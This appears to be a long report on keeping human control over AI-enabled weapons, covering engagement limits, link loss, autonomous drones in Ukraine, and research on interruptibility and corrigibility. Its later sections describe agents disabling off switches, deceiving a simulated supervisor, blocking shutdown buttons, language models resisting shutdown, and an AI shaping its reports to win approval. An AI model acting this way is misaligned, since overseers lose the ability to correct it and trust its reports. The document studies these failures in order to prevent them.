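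Suppose a ship's weapon system is in an automatic mode, 30 friendly aircraft pass the ship each hour, and the system mistakes one in 10,000 for a missile. Over 24 hours, that makes 720 passes and about a 7% chance of firing on at least one friendly aircraft. If the captain allows automatic fire for only two hours, the chance falls to 0.6%, and if the captain also confines it to a sector with half the traffic, to 0.3%.

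If a fault made every friendly aircraft look like a missile, the limits on duration and area would still leave 30 aircraft exposed. A limit of two engagements before a person must renew permission would stop the shooting after two. CNAS warns that a fully autonomous weapon with this kind of fault could go on attacking friendly forces until it ran out of ammunition. Patriot's crews could halt the system after each of its two mistaken shootings, which prevented many more. CNAS reports that the day after the Tornado's loss, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot destroyed the radar.

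Limiting the number of automatic engagements has a drawback, because ships and batteries have automatic modes mainly for attacks by many missiles at once. With a limit of two, the crew would have to engage the third missile themselves and may not have time. A captain could set a low limit for routine patrols and raise it when an attack begins, provided somebody recognises the attack soon enough.

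### Sensor readings and real objects

The invented doctrine statement covers anything fast, low, close and silent, whether or not it is a missile. Critics of automated weapons can fairly object that the crew has limited which readings make the ship fire, but not which objects it fires at. The Tornado is a clear example, because its speed, altitude and angle of descent all fitted the criteria, which the computer applied correctly. The Cove, an Australian Army website, concludes from this case that automatic systems work within the parameters people give them.

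The usual reply is that readings and objects have to match only among the things likely to be present when the weapon is active. Suppose a rule catches every missile and wrongly matches one friendly flight in 1,000. At the 2003 ratio of about 4,600 friendly sorties per missile, the rule would produce 4.6 false matches for every true one, so 82% of its matches would be friendly aircraft. If commanders routed most flights through safe corridors, as the Defense Science Board recommended, and left only ten in the defended area for each missile, friendly aircraft would make up about 1% of matches, with no change to the rule or the radar.

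Patriot's history supports the reply. One of the contractor's engineers told Hawley that its automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s American system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley considers that logic appropriate for Safeguard, because misidentification was much less likely at that altitude and a nuclear war would justify more risk. The Army then used the same logic for Patriot in airspace full of friendly aircraft. Safeguard was never used in combat, so the comparison rests on judgement, but there was clearly less friendly traffic where it was designed to intercept missiles.

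People do not always identify objects better than a rule does. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes, an Aegis cruiser, mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. The airliner was on a normal commercial route and its transponder was working, so the ship's readings were a better guide to what it was than the crew's beliefs. Scharre argues that the Aegis system would not have fired under well-written doctrine.

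The reply works only while the narrow conditions hold. A friendly pilot with battle damage may leave the corridor, and an enemy who learns its location may send a missile along it. The acceptable share of wrong targets also depends on the stakes. One percent may be tolerable for a ship about to be hit, but not for a battery beside a civilian airport.

Narrow conditions are harder to choose when a system's targeting rules come from machine learning. With Aegis, a crew can work out which friendly aircraft fly below an altitude limit of 100 m. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US advocacy group, pointed out in a 2026 paper that engineers can trace why a system like Aegis or Patriot produced a given output, whereas a trained network's rules are opaque and its accuracy can fall without warning in unfamiliar surroundings. A captain could still restrict such a network by area, time and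 number of shots, but would have much less idea of which harmless objects it might mistake for a target.

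## Changing the settings in flight and losing the link

Crews sometimes have to change a limit while the system is in the middle of a task. Suppose the pilot of the invented aircraft has fired a missile, and the AI is using the radar to send it updates on the target's position. The pilot now wants the radar back to look for a fighter. If the gateway cut the AI off, the missile would fly to the target's last predicted position. If the target was moving at 250 m/s and turned back at that moment, it could be almost 5 km from there ten seconds later, and the missile's own small radar might not find it.

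A safer gateway would handle the change as a sequence:

1. **Request.** The pilot asks for the AI's radar setting to become "off". The message names the new setting instead of flipping a switch, so a repeated message can't turn the radar back on.
2. **Authority check.** The gateway confirms that this person may make this change. A ground crew, for example, might have permission to tighten the pilot's settings but not to loosen them.
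3. **Safe moment.** The gateway checks what the change would interrupt. It tells the pilot that the missile needs the radar for another eight seconds, and the pilot can wait or take the radar anyway.
4. **Transfer.** The pilot or a backup behaviour takes over the radar as the AI loses it.
5. **Confirmation.** The display changes only after the radar has reported who controls it.

The wait for a safe moment needs a time limit, and the gateway should refuse new tasks from the AI as soon as a request to change the setting arrives. Otherwise an AI that always had a task in progress could keep the radar indefinitely. Some changes, such as turning off weapon release, should take effect immediately.

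The transfer can leave nobody in control. If the pilot turns off the AI's access to the jammer, intending to operate it personally, and is then distracted by a warning light, nobody is jamming. One remedy is to complete the transfer only when the pilot accepts it, and to start the backup behaviour if that takes more than, say, three seconds. For a radar, the backup could be a fixed sweep of the sky. The same problem arises when software starts the change. The Lieber Institute describes run-time monitors that hand control back to a human operator when necessary, which helps only if the operator is ready to take over.

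A remote operator may also not know whether a change has gone through. If the aircraft turns off its jammer but its reply gets lost, the operator's screen should show the setting as unconfirmed until a reply arrives.

### Limits that the aircraft cannot meet

If an operator raises the altitude floor to 1,500 m while the aircraft is flying at 1,200 m, the aircraft is immediately outside its limits. A monitor would hand control to the backup behaviour, but engineers normally design backups to keep an aircraft within its limits, not to return it to them. The backup in the X-62A tests, for example, was a turn at constant altitude, which would keep the aircraft circling below the new floor.

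An aircraft may also be unable to meet a new floor that is still below it. By the earlier calculation, an aircraft at 1,700 m and descending at 150 m/s can meet a floor no higher than 1,250 m. The interface could show this limit beside the box where the operator types the new floor.

Designers of civilian drones have already faced this problem. In ArduPilot, a widely used open-source autopilot, an aircraft below its minimum altitude levels off or climbs, and the pilot regains control of altitude only at the minimum, according to ArduPilot's *Fly-By-Wire Low Altitude Limit*. This is sensible for a student pilot, but an automatic climb could expose a military aircraft hiding from radar in a valley.

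Every flight also begins and ends on the ground, below any floor, which is presumably why ArduPilot leaves the minimum-altitude fence off when it switches on the other fences. On the project's forum, someone replying to *How is a vehicle supposed to land with a geo fencing floor* had found it "virtually impossible" to take over because the autopilot kept switching back to its return mode. ArduPilot can also block mode changes after a breach until the vehicle is back inside the fence. This prevents a pilot from cancelling a recovery by mistake, but it is unhelpful if the fence itself is wrong.

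The gateway could reject an impossible limit and offer the nearest achievable one. It could also hold the new floor as "pending" and enforce the old one until the aircraft has climbed. The display would have to distinguish pending limits from active ones, or the operator might rely on a floor that the gateway was not yet enforcing.

### The Talon IQ flight

The most detailed public account of switching control between AI programs in flight concerns Northrop Grumman's Talon IQ, a crewed jet that the company converted to test mission autonomy software. On 15 April 2026, a test pilot flew it to altitude over Mojave, California, and handed control to Northrop's own program, Prism. *Northrop Grumman completes eighth mission autonomy test flight, proving mid-flight software swap* (McDonald, 2026) reports that control then passed to software from two other companies, Accelint and Applied Intuition,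 and back to Prism during a three-hour flight.

Breaking Defense's *Northrop Grumman’s Talon IQ testbed hot-swaps AI brains mid-flight* (2026) explains that Prism kept overall control of the mission and handed over only individual "skills", such as flying a combat air patrol. In a test the month before, Prism had handed full control to Hivemind, a program from Shield AI, and later taken it back. Separate flight-control software kept the aircraft stable throughout both tests. This makes the transfer much safer, because the aircraft can keep flying even if no mission program is sending commands for a moment.

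The flight is good evidence that one aircraft can switch between programs from different companies without landing. Anduril had made a similar switch on 24 February with its uncrewed YFQ-44A, though at a planned break. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril CCA Switches AI Pilots Midflight* reports that Hivemind finished a series of test points before Anduril's own Lattice software took over and repeated them.

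Neither flight did much to test an operator changing a limit. Northrop had queued the Talon IQ programs in advance, and its director Dan Salluce described Prism, not the pilot, as selecting the skills. The swaps changed which program performed a task, but nothing indicates that they changed how much authority software had over the aircraft. A distracted pilot also needs time to catch up before taking over, while a program can already be running on the same data. The company's announcement, reproduced in EDR Magazine's *Northrop Grumman’s Talon IQ swaps autonomy skills in flight* (2026), calls the swap flawless but gives no data on failed or refused handovers. It also lists Applied Intuition before Accelint, the reverse of the order McDonald gives. A harder test would be to make one of the programs fail halfway through a steep turn and see what took over. A pilot was aboard in case of trouble,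 but was "mostly hands-off", according to an executive at the company that built the aircraft.

### Tighten at once, loosen slowly

Software may also change the settings on its own, such as when jamming weakens the link to the operator. In another 2026 article for the Modern War Institute, Burak Oktenli argues that a weapon should lose a permission as soon as the evidence behind it fails, and regain the permission only after the evidence has been good for some time, an independent source has confirmed it, or an operator has given fresh input.

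Oktenli worries about what he calls permission flapping, the same switching back and forth that a latched Simplex design prevents. Thermostats avoid it with hysteresis, turning on and off at different thresholds. On a battlefield, an enemy may cause the flapping deliberately.

Oktenli gives no numbers, so the ones here are invented. Suppose the aircraft is now uncrewed and scores its link from 0 to 1. It restricts the AI when the score falls below 0.6 and restores the permissions only after the score has been above 0.8 for ten seconds. The table compares this with a rule that uses 0.6 as the threshold for both changes, over one minute in which the link scores 0.4 when jammed and 0.9 when clear.

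| What happens to the link | Single threshold | Asymmetric rule |
|---|---|---|
| Jammed for 3 seconds, clear for 3, repeatedly | 20 changes, full permissions for 30 seconds | Restricted throughout |
| Jammed for 1 second in every 10 | 12 changes, full permissions for 54 seconds | Restricted throughout |
| One dropout of 1 second | Restricted for 1 second | Restricted for 11 seconds |
| One dropout of 1 second, then a steady 0.7 | Restricted for 1 second | Restricted until an operator steps in |

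With a single threshold, an enemy can use a pulsed jammer to choose when the AI may act. The asymmetric rule prevents this, but it lets the enemy keep the AI restricted for as long as it likes by jamming for one second in ten. A harmless dropout also restricts the AI for longer, and an aircraft whose link score settles at 0.7 may stay restricted even though that score would never have triggered the restriction.

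Oktenli considers the objection that an enemy could create a sanctuary by jamming continuously. He replies that keeping full permissions on poor evidence "simply converts uncertainty into permission", and that planners should decide beforehand what a restricted weapon may still do. For example, it might be allowed to navigate, follow a target or relay data, but not attack. This answer is reasonable if those tasks are useful by themselves. But the enemy would still be safe from attack by that weapon, and how much that matters depends on the mission.

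He also proposes tying each restored permission to the evidence that justified it. If the link drops after an operator approves jamming one radar, and the AI is tracking a different radar when the link returns, the approval should not carry over. Oktenli wants testers to attack the recovery rule and plot the weapon's permissions over time, but he does not report any such test.

### What to do when the link is lost

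An order to tighten a setting cannot reach an aircraft whose link is dead. Designers can get around this by making permissions expire. The operator's console might renew the jammer's permission every ten seconds, each time for thirty seconds. If the link fails, the permission expires within thirty seconds without anyone sending a message. Automatic renewals show that the link works, but not that anyone is watching. Renewing by hand would show that someone is watching, but would give the operator another task.

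Expiry covers single permissions, and the aircraft also needs a plan for the rest of its flight. The main choices are these.

| Choice | Where it works | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the last settings | Short dropouts during harmless tasks | Permissions outlast the situation they were meant for |
| Shrink the permissions on a timer | Long missions with an unreliable link | The enemy waits for the timer to run out |
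| Return to base | Safe airspace and working navigation | The way home crosses air defences |
| Hold position | Links that should recover soon | Fuel runs low, and a circling aircraft is easy to hit |
| Continue with more autonomy | Missions planned for heavy jamming | Nobody can correct a mistake |

Open-source autopilots offer several of these choices as ordinary menu items. PX4's *Safety Configuration (Failsafes)* lets the user set how long the link must be lost before the drone reacts and whether it then holds, returns, lands, shuts off its motors or does nothing. If the drone loses its hand controller's signal, it can hold while waiting for the signal to return and then take the selected action. QGroundControl, a program for planning and supervising drone flights, includes an option to continue the mission.

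PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration* states that when two failures trigger different actions, the drone takes the more severe one, so if one triggers a return and the other a landing, the drone lands. Landing may be right over a field in peacetime, but over enemy territory it could let the enemy capture the aircraft.

Losing the link also changes what the settings mean. On the uncrewed version of the invented aircraft, the route is set to "recommend" and the jammer to "act after approval". With nobody to receive a recommendation or approve a request, both settings amount to "off". The jammer can stay off, but the aircraft still needs a route, and a rule that reduces every permission when the link is lost would leave it with no way to get home. Either the AI needs more authority over the route, or a simple backup has to fly a course that planners chose before take-off.

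### When doing nothing is dangerous

In an earlier Modern War Institute article, Oktenli recommends that for the most serious actions, a system wait a limited time for approval and otherwise "fail toward inaction". He argues that a weapon that acts by default can finish before its supervisor can react, which makes the supervision a formality. Inaction is also easier to reverse, because a crew can often attack a depot the next day but can't undo a bombing.

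That reasoning is weaker when delay can also cause irreversible harm. Suppose an uncrewed launcher protects an airbase, and the enemy jams its link just before firing 20 missiles at the base. If the launcher holds for 30 seconds, missiles flying at 280 m/s come 8.4 km closer. If it then aborts, they hit the base. An enemy who knew about this default could reliably disable the defence by jamming the link.

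Keeping the launcher fully automatic whenever its link fails would repeat the risk that Patriot crews ran in 2003. A compromise is to let the launcher keep a narrow permission to fire in defence after it loses the link. For example, it could fire only at fast objects heading for the base, at close range, and up to a set number of times. Commanders would have to set this permission before the jamming started, when they knew least about what would be in the air. Oktenli accepts that a short-range defence facing a mass attack needs a different recovery rule from a loitering munition near civilians, but does not specify that rule.

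### Weapons that choose targets without a link

In Ukraine, the usual response to jamming is to have the drone continue its attack on a target that a person has already chosen. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which summarises a New York Times investigation, reports that machine vision has been used at scale only for this last stage. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) calls this "last mile targeting" and treats such systems separately from weapons that are autonomous throughout an engagement. According to Outlook India (2026), Ukraine's defence ministry said that with its newer interceptor drones, an operator selects the incoming drone and orders the attack, and the interceptor then carries it out.

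The evidence that weapons have also picked their own targets varies in quality. The earliest case rests on a claim by Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, who told New Scientist that ten quadcopters in a "Terminator mode" had attacked Russian positions in 2024. "There is no connection to the drone at all," he said, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026). Nobody watched the strikes by video, but people concluded from piloted drones sent afterwards that the quadcopters had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck". Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the test near Chasiv Yar and notes that Kyiv has not confirmed it. Ukraine officially bans fully autonomous targeting of people in the final stage of an attack.

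There is better evidence for the Ukrainian government's own tests. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, told the New York Times that Ukraine had tested a fully autonomous system in occupied Crimea. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* lists the targets as fuel storage and military equipment. Meduza found no reports of deaths from those attacks.

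The best-documented fatal case is a Russian strike on the city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, which killed three civilians. Ukrainian investigators concluded that operators had sent a small Molniya drone towards a petrol station and that its software had chosen the exact target, probably propane tanks. The drones they examined had cameras and Nvidia Jetson Orin modules, small computers that cost a few hundred dollars, but no antennas for an operator's signals. The group of about six drones that attacked that day transmitted nothing by radio. The stored data was not encrypted, and investigators found terrain images for navigation and code listing the kinds of object to attack.

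Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, called the module the best evidence that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI, according to Antena 3's *„Vom trăi într-un film «Terminator». Nu e o glumă”*. But a drone might carry such a computer only to navigate by camera. This could also be true of the V2U, another Russian attack drone, in which Ukrainian intelligence found a Jetson Orin. The target list in the Molniya's code is stronger evidence, though Ukrainian officials, who represent one side in the war, are its source. Meduza notes that the New York Times photographed modules from two other drones but did not show the wreckage of the one that killed the civilians. Russia has not publicly confirmed that its drones select targets.

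The drone failed to clear an apartment building on its way to the petrol station, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. Even if the investigators are right, the software's choice of target did not directly cause the deaths, and a stricter list of permitted targets would not have prevented them. An operator with a working link might have steered around the building or called off the attack.

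Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, argues that once a drone is jammed, only what people entered before launch matters for deciding who is liable, and that nobody can check afterwards what the drone detected. Zaporizhzhia is a partial exception to the second point because some drones there failed to explode and left readable data, though encryption could make such data unreadable. The city's defenders have propped plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse the drones' image recognition. If this works, a drone may attack something else nearby, and its operators could not stop it without a link.

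## How a learning system responds to restriction and interruption

Turning off one function can change the best use of the others. Suppose the AI on the invented aircraft has learned in a simulator that approaching an enemy missile radar is worth +8 points if it can use the jammer and −5 if it can't. Staying away is worth +2 either way. If the pilot turns off the jammer and the AI has no information about the change, it still approaches and gets −5 instead of the +8 it predicted. The access gateway blocks the jamming command, but by then the aircraft is within range of the missiles.

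The obvious remedy is to give the AI the permission table as an input and vary the settings during practice, because the AI learns nothing from an input that never changes. Suppose the jammer is on in 80% of practice runs. Without this input, the AI learns the average value of approaching, 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × (−5) = 5.4, and always approaches. With it, the AI approaches only when the jammer is on, stays away otherwise, and averages 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 2 = 6.8. If the jammer were on in fewer than 54% of runs, the AI without the input would always stay away, even when the jammer was on.

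Practising every configuration becomes impractical as the number of configurations grows. The Air Force's figure for ARTUµ is half a million runs. Divided evenly, that would be about 1,950 runs for each of the 256 configurations in the earlier example, but only about three for each of the 160,000 configurations. A neural network can apply what it learns in one configuration to similar ones, though testers would have to check that it does.

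### Action masking

Reinforcement learning uses rewards to train a program, called an agent. The agent's rule for choosing actions is called a policy. The policy usually gives each action a score and converts the scores into probabilities. Action masking changes the scores of forbidden actions before this conversion. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) gives an example with four actions that all score 1, so each has a 25% chance. To forbid one, the mask replaces its score with a huge negative number, such as −100,000,000. Its probability drops to practically zero, and the others rise to 33% each. The mask also stops that training step from changing the forbidden action's score.

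Huang and Ontañón compared masking invalid actions with penalizing them in a simplified strategy game where a worker harvests resources. The masked agents scored 40 points on maps of every size. The penalized agents matched this on the smallest map with the best choice of penalty, but they never averaged more than 1 point on the larger maps. On the largest map, usually only two of the 576 squares from which an agent could pick a unit held one it could use, so agents without a mask rarely found a useful action.

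Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, offer an explanation for such failures. Suppose an agent has to walk down a corridor and then descend a staircase. "Descend" does nothing in the corridor, so training makes it less likely there. The network uses many of the same parameters for the corridor and the staircase, so "descend" also becomes less likely at the staircase, before the agent has ever reached it. Under certain conditions, its probability there is at most

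e^(−K) / n

where n is the number of actions and K is the suppression that has built up during training. With four actions and K = 3, that is about 1%. An AI that lost points for trying to jam while the jammer was off could similarly stop jamming almost entirely before it met a situation in which the pilot allowed it.

Agents can come to depend on their masks. When Huang and Ontañón removed the masks after training, the average score fell from 40 to about 34 on the smallest map and 17 on the two largest. Zabounidis and colleagues trained a network to predict which actions were valid, and using its predictions in place of the true mask lowered the score by only about 2%. An aircraft should not need these predictions because the gateway already holds the permission table and can supply the mask.

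Masking alone doesn't solve the jammer problem, because it forbids jamming but not approaching. The AI will still approach unless the value it has learned for approaching depends on the pilot's setting. Huang and Ontañón's masks also followed from the state of the game, which the agent could see, but an AI can't tell from the landscape which switches a pilot has set.

### Shielding

A shield, by contrast, can take later consequences into account. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes how to build one from a formal safety rule and a simplified model of the environment. Designers can put the shield before the agent, where it offers only safe actions, or after it, where it replaces only unsafe actions. A shield after the agent does much the same job as run-time assurance, but it also operates during training. If the model included the enemy's missiles, a shield could rule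 out the approach itself while the jammer was off.

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests shields in two small grid worlds. In one, the agent crosses slippery ground near lava, and in the other it avoids an adversary. The software computes each shield once, before training. It assumes the adversary will behave in the worst possible way, so the agent can learn its task without also having to learn by trial and error how to avoid capture. The rules of a grid world are known exactly, but a shield for the jammer would depend on estimates of the range of the enemy's missiles, which the enemy has good reason to hide.

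### Safe interruptibility

An operator may also step in while the AI is acting, and an AI that is still learning can learn the wrong lesson from the interruption. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside, which is the more important job. It rains half the time, and when it does, the robot's owner shuts it down and carries it inside to protect it, so it earns nothing. Ignoring the time it takes to go out, outdoor work then averages 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors.

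Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change to the robot's own behaviour. Let π be the policy that it has learned and π_INT the one that the operator imposes, such as "stop moving". After a history h, the probability that the robot takes action a is

θ I(h) π_INT(a | h) + (1 − θ I(h)) π(a | h)

I(h) is a number from 0 to 1 that is high when the situation, or a signal from the operator, calls for an interruption. θ caps the chance that the interruption goes ahead. θ starts below 1 and rises towards 1, because a robot that people always stopped at the door would never learn the value of working outdoors. As a result, some early presses of the button have no effect, which is acceptable in a simulator but not in an armed aircraft.

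The policy π is safely interruptible if, for any I and any π_INT, there is a schedule for θ under which

V(optimal policy) − V(π) → 0

as time passes. V is the expected future reward if no more interruptions occur, starting from the situations that the interrupted robot has reached. In other words, the robot ends up acting as well as it would if nobody were ever going to interrupt it again. It has no reason to avoid interruptions or to provoke them.

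Q-learning, a standard method, has this property. It stores a value Q(s, a) for taking action a in situation s. After the robot receives a reward r and arrives in a new situation s′, Q-learning moves the stored value towards

r + γ × (the highest Q(s′, a′) for any action a′)

where γ, a number below 1, discounts later rewards. A similar method called Sarsa moves it towards

r + γ × Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action that the robot took next

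Q-learning updates its estimates using the best available action. When a person shuts the robot down in the rain, that action is still to carry a box, so Q-learning continues to value going outside at about 1. Sarsa includes the forced shutdown in its average, so it values going outside at 0.5 and keeps the robot indoors. Orseau and Armstrong fix this with a small change to Sarsa. When somebody interrupts the robot, the update uses an action drawn from the robot's own policy instead of the forced one.

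The proofs for both methods assume a finite number of situations and unlimited practice of every action in each, so for an aircraft they are at best a guide to which methods to prefer. Orseau and Armstrong also point out that scheduled interruptions need a different approach. If the pilot is going to take the radar back in eight seconds, the AI should use those seconds to finish guiding its missile, which it can't do if it acts as though no interruption is coming.

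### The off-switch game

An agent that plans ahead may have a reason to avoid an interruption it has never experienced. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses this with a robot that wants to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the human decides whether to allow it.

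Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4, and the human knows which. The three choices are worth:

- Act at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2
- Switch off: 0
- Wait for the human: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Waiting is best because the human stops the action only when it would do harm. More generally, let U be the value of the action and p(U) the probability that the human allows an action of that value. The advantage of waiting over the better of the other two choices is

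Δ = E[p(U) × U] − max{E[U], 0}

where E means the expected value. A perfectly informed human allows the action whenever U is positive and stops it whenever U is negative, so the first term is the expected value of whichever is larger, U or 0. This can never be less than E[U] or less than 0, so Δ is never negative.

The result changes if the robot is certain and the human sometimes errs. A robot that is sure an action is worth +10 gets 10 by acting. If it defers to a human who wrongly stops it one time in ten, it gets 0.9 × 10 = 9 on average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot certain of the action's value should defer only to a human who never errs. They add that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the child switch it off.

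The uncertain robot can tolerate much more human error. If the human is wrong one time in ten in either direction, waiting is worth 0.6 × 0.9 × 10 + 0.4 × 0.1 × (−20) = 4.6. Waiting remains the best choice until the human is wrong about 43% of the time. But in the paper's simulations, uncertainty beyond what the evidence justified made the robot less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose from, so designers can't simply make it as uncertain as possible.

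When an AI's jammer is set to "act after approval", the gateway prevents the AI from jamming until the pilot approves. The AI's incentives still matter, because the pilot decides partly on the basis of what the AI reports. If training rewards the AI for successful jamming and gives it no reason to value the pilot's judgement, it could learn to describe threats in whatever way gets approval.

The game also assumes that waiting does no harm. If the delay lets a missile get closer and this takes away c points, waiting scores 6 − c, so the robot does better by switching off when c is above 6. The human may also lack information that the AI has. In an example from *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), a person wants to delete some files. Only the person knows which version of the operating system the computer runs, and only the AI knows which versions its code works on. The paper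 shows that even when the human is rational, the best joint strategy can have the AI sometimes act without asking. A pilot and an AI often each know something the other doesn't, since the AI may have analysed a signal that the pilot has not seen, while the pilot knows the wider plan.

### Corrigibility and Thornley's theorem

Nate Soares and colleagues proposed a broader goal in 2015, which they called corrigibility. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, lists their four conditions. A corrigible agent:

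- tolerates or helps its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off
- does not manipulate or deceive them
- tends to repair safety measures that break
- preserves their ability to correct it as it changes

According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the best result of the 2015 work was a robot indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off.

In 2024, the philosopher Elliott Thornley narrowed the goal to an agent that shuts down when somebody presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proved that the second requirement is hard to meet if six assumptions about the agent hold. Most are standard in decision theory, including that the agent has consistent preferences and plans by predicting its later choices. The most contested is that the agent cares only about the results of interfering with the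 button, not about the interference itself. An agent that fits these assumptions will reliably interfere if it prefers any outcome of staying on to an outcome of being off, or the reverse.

For example, suppose there is a 50% chance that somebody presses the button. The agent can reduce that chance to 10% by blocking the button or raise it to 90% by pressing it. Being off is worth 0.

| Value of staying on | Leave the button alone | Block it | Press it |
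|---|---|---|---|
| +6 | 3.0 | **5.4** | 0.6 |
| −2 | −1.0 | −1.8 | **−0.2** |

The agent leaves the button alone only if staying on is worth exactly as much as being off.

Thorstad replies that the theorem omits the effect of a person asking the agent to stop. Thorstad's dog would rather eat something disgusting than not, but drops it when told to. A request to stop may be evidence that continuing would go badly, and the agent may also value doing what people ask. Suppose an agent estimates a 90% chance that continuing is worth +6 and a 10% chance that it is worth −20, for an average of 3.4. If a request to stop raises the chance of the bad outcome to 50%, the average falls to −7, and the agent now prefers to be off.

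The reply is sound for an agent that responds to requests in either of these ways. A program that earns a fixed score for finding launchers responds in neither way unless its designers make it do so. Thorstad is also writing about AI whose actions would cause an existential catastrophe, where a request to stop is a dramatic warning. A pilot who turns off a jammer may just want to use the radio, so the request is much weaker evidence that jamming would do harm.

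Carissa Cullen, Thornley and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by training agents in simple grid worlds to have no preference between longer and shorter runs. The agents chose roughly at random between run lengths and collected nearly as many coins as possible within each. Thorstad objects that this can reduce the total reward. If a short run offers one coin and a long run ten, such an agent averages 5.5, while an ordinary agent gets ten. An aircraft designed this way might end a search early for no good reason.

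Researchers have also found that language models sometimes act against being shut down, though Thorstad notes that clearer instructions have greatly reduced the behaviour.

### Switching off one function

Turning off the whole agent can raise the agent's own score, as in the second row of the table, but turning off a single function almost never does. An AI that has the jammer can always choose not to use it, so its best plan with the jammer scores at least as well as its best plan without it. An AI that only maximised its score would therefore never have a reason to turn the jammer off and would often have one to keep it on. In the opening example, keeping the jammer on raises its score by 8 − 2 = 6 points.

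The AI also keeps running after it loses the jammer, so it can look for substitutes. It might trigger the jammer through the self-protection program or learn to avoid places where the pilot tends to restrict it.

Some conditions proposed for whole-agent shutdown also don't apply when only a single function is switched off. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) proposes that an agent's preferences about shutdown be independent of its preferences among other actions. They can't be independent in the single-function case, because the AI should prefer approaching the radar when the jammer is on and staying away when it is off.

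The most relevant experiments are in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021), which studies what different algorithms learn when something changes or blocks the actions they choose. In one test, an agent could work on a real task or in a simulation, and in either it could do the job honestly or exploit a flaw in the scoring. Honest work earned 2 points on the real task and 0 in the simulation, while cheating earned 3 and 1. If the agent chose the real task, a supervisor first checked how it would behave in the simulation. If it would cheat there, the supervisor stopped any attempt to cheat on the real task, which left the agent with −3 points.

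Two other tests used small grids. In one, a supervisor might stop the agent from moving unless the agent first disabled its off switch. In the other, the agent could drink whisky for a small reward, but doing so would make many of its later moves random.

| Algorithm | Supervised task | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Cheats openly and gets stopped | No | Yes |
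| Repaired Sarsa | Cheats openly and gets stopped | No | Yes |
| Ordinary Sarsa | Cheats in the simulation, where nobody intervenes | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Behaves in the simulation and cheats on the real task | Yes | No |

Evolution strategies, which try many variants of a policy and favour those that score best, scored highest on the supervised task by deceiving the supervisor. Langlois and Everitt suggest that Q-learning and the repaired Sarsa may be preferable despite their low scores, because they make the flaw in the scoring obvious. The result is relevant to anyone who checks an AI in a simulator before it flies, as the VENOM engineers planned to, although it arose only because the check was part of the agent's training.

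No algorithm handled both the off switch and the whisky correctly. Those that left the off switch alone had learned as if nothing would ever change their actions, and for the same reason they ignored the effects of the whisky. An AI with a jammer needs to behave well in both ways: it should take the loss of the jammer into account by staying away from the radar, and it should not try to stop the pilot from turning the jammer off.

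Langlois and Everitt suggest that designers can get both by choosing which changes the algorithm treats as part of the world. On the aircraft, designers could show the AI the current setting and record its command as "jam" even when the gateway blocked it. The AI would then learn that jamming achieves nothing while the switch is off. If designers also kept the setting fixed throughout each practice run, the AI would get no practice at influencing it. But the AI would plan as if the current setting would last, so it might approach a radar just before the pilot blocked it from jamming.

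### When learning stops before deployment

An AI that stops learning before deployment can't develop new habits from being interrupted in flight. Orseau and Armstrong note that designers can make a policy safely interruptible by training it without interruptions, fixing it, and only then adding the means to interrupt it. The problem is harder when an agent has to keep learning while people interrupt it.

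A fixed policy keeps whatever it learned from restrictions in training, which may include ways around them. But an AI trained without restrictions would approach a missile radar even when it wasn't allowed to use its jammer. Designers need to include the settings in training and then test what the AI has learned from them, including how it behaves when it could influence the pilot's choice of setting.

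The AI can also learn between flights if engineers retrain it on recorded missions. If pilots often take the radar back over a particular valley, the AI may learn that searching there earns few points, and the next version may avoid the valley. Deleting the interrupted flights from the records doesn't reliably fix this. Orseau and Armstrong warn that it is likely to introduce a bias of its own. For example, if pilots mostly interrupt dangerous approaches, the remaining records will make approaching look safer than it is.

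### Control failures in military AI agents

An AI that keeps a memory and revises its plans can work around an order during a single mission, even if its learned parameters are fixed. *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) lists this among six ways people could lose control of military agents built on language models.

| Failure | What happens |
|---|---|
| Interpretive divergence | The agent interprets an order differently from what the operator meant |
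| Correction absorption | The agent accepts a correction but barely changes what it does |
| Belief resistance | The agent's own evidence outweighs the operator's judgement |
| Commitment irreversibility | Many small, authorised actions add up to something that nobody can undo |
| State divergence | The operator's picture of what the agent is doing goes out of date |
| Cascade severance | Agents in a group react defensively to one another and all become harder to correct |

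Sahoo argues that most of these have no counterpart in older military automation, but accepts that state divergence has a partial one. The Patriot director's 2003 mistake about the batteries' mode is an example.

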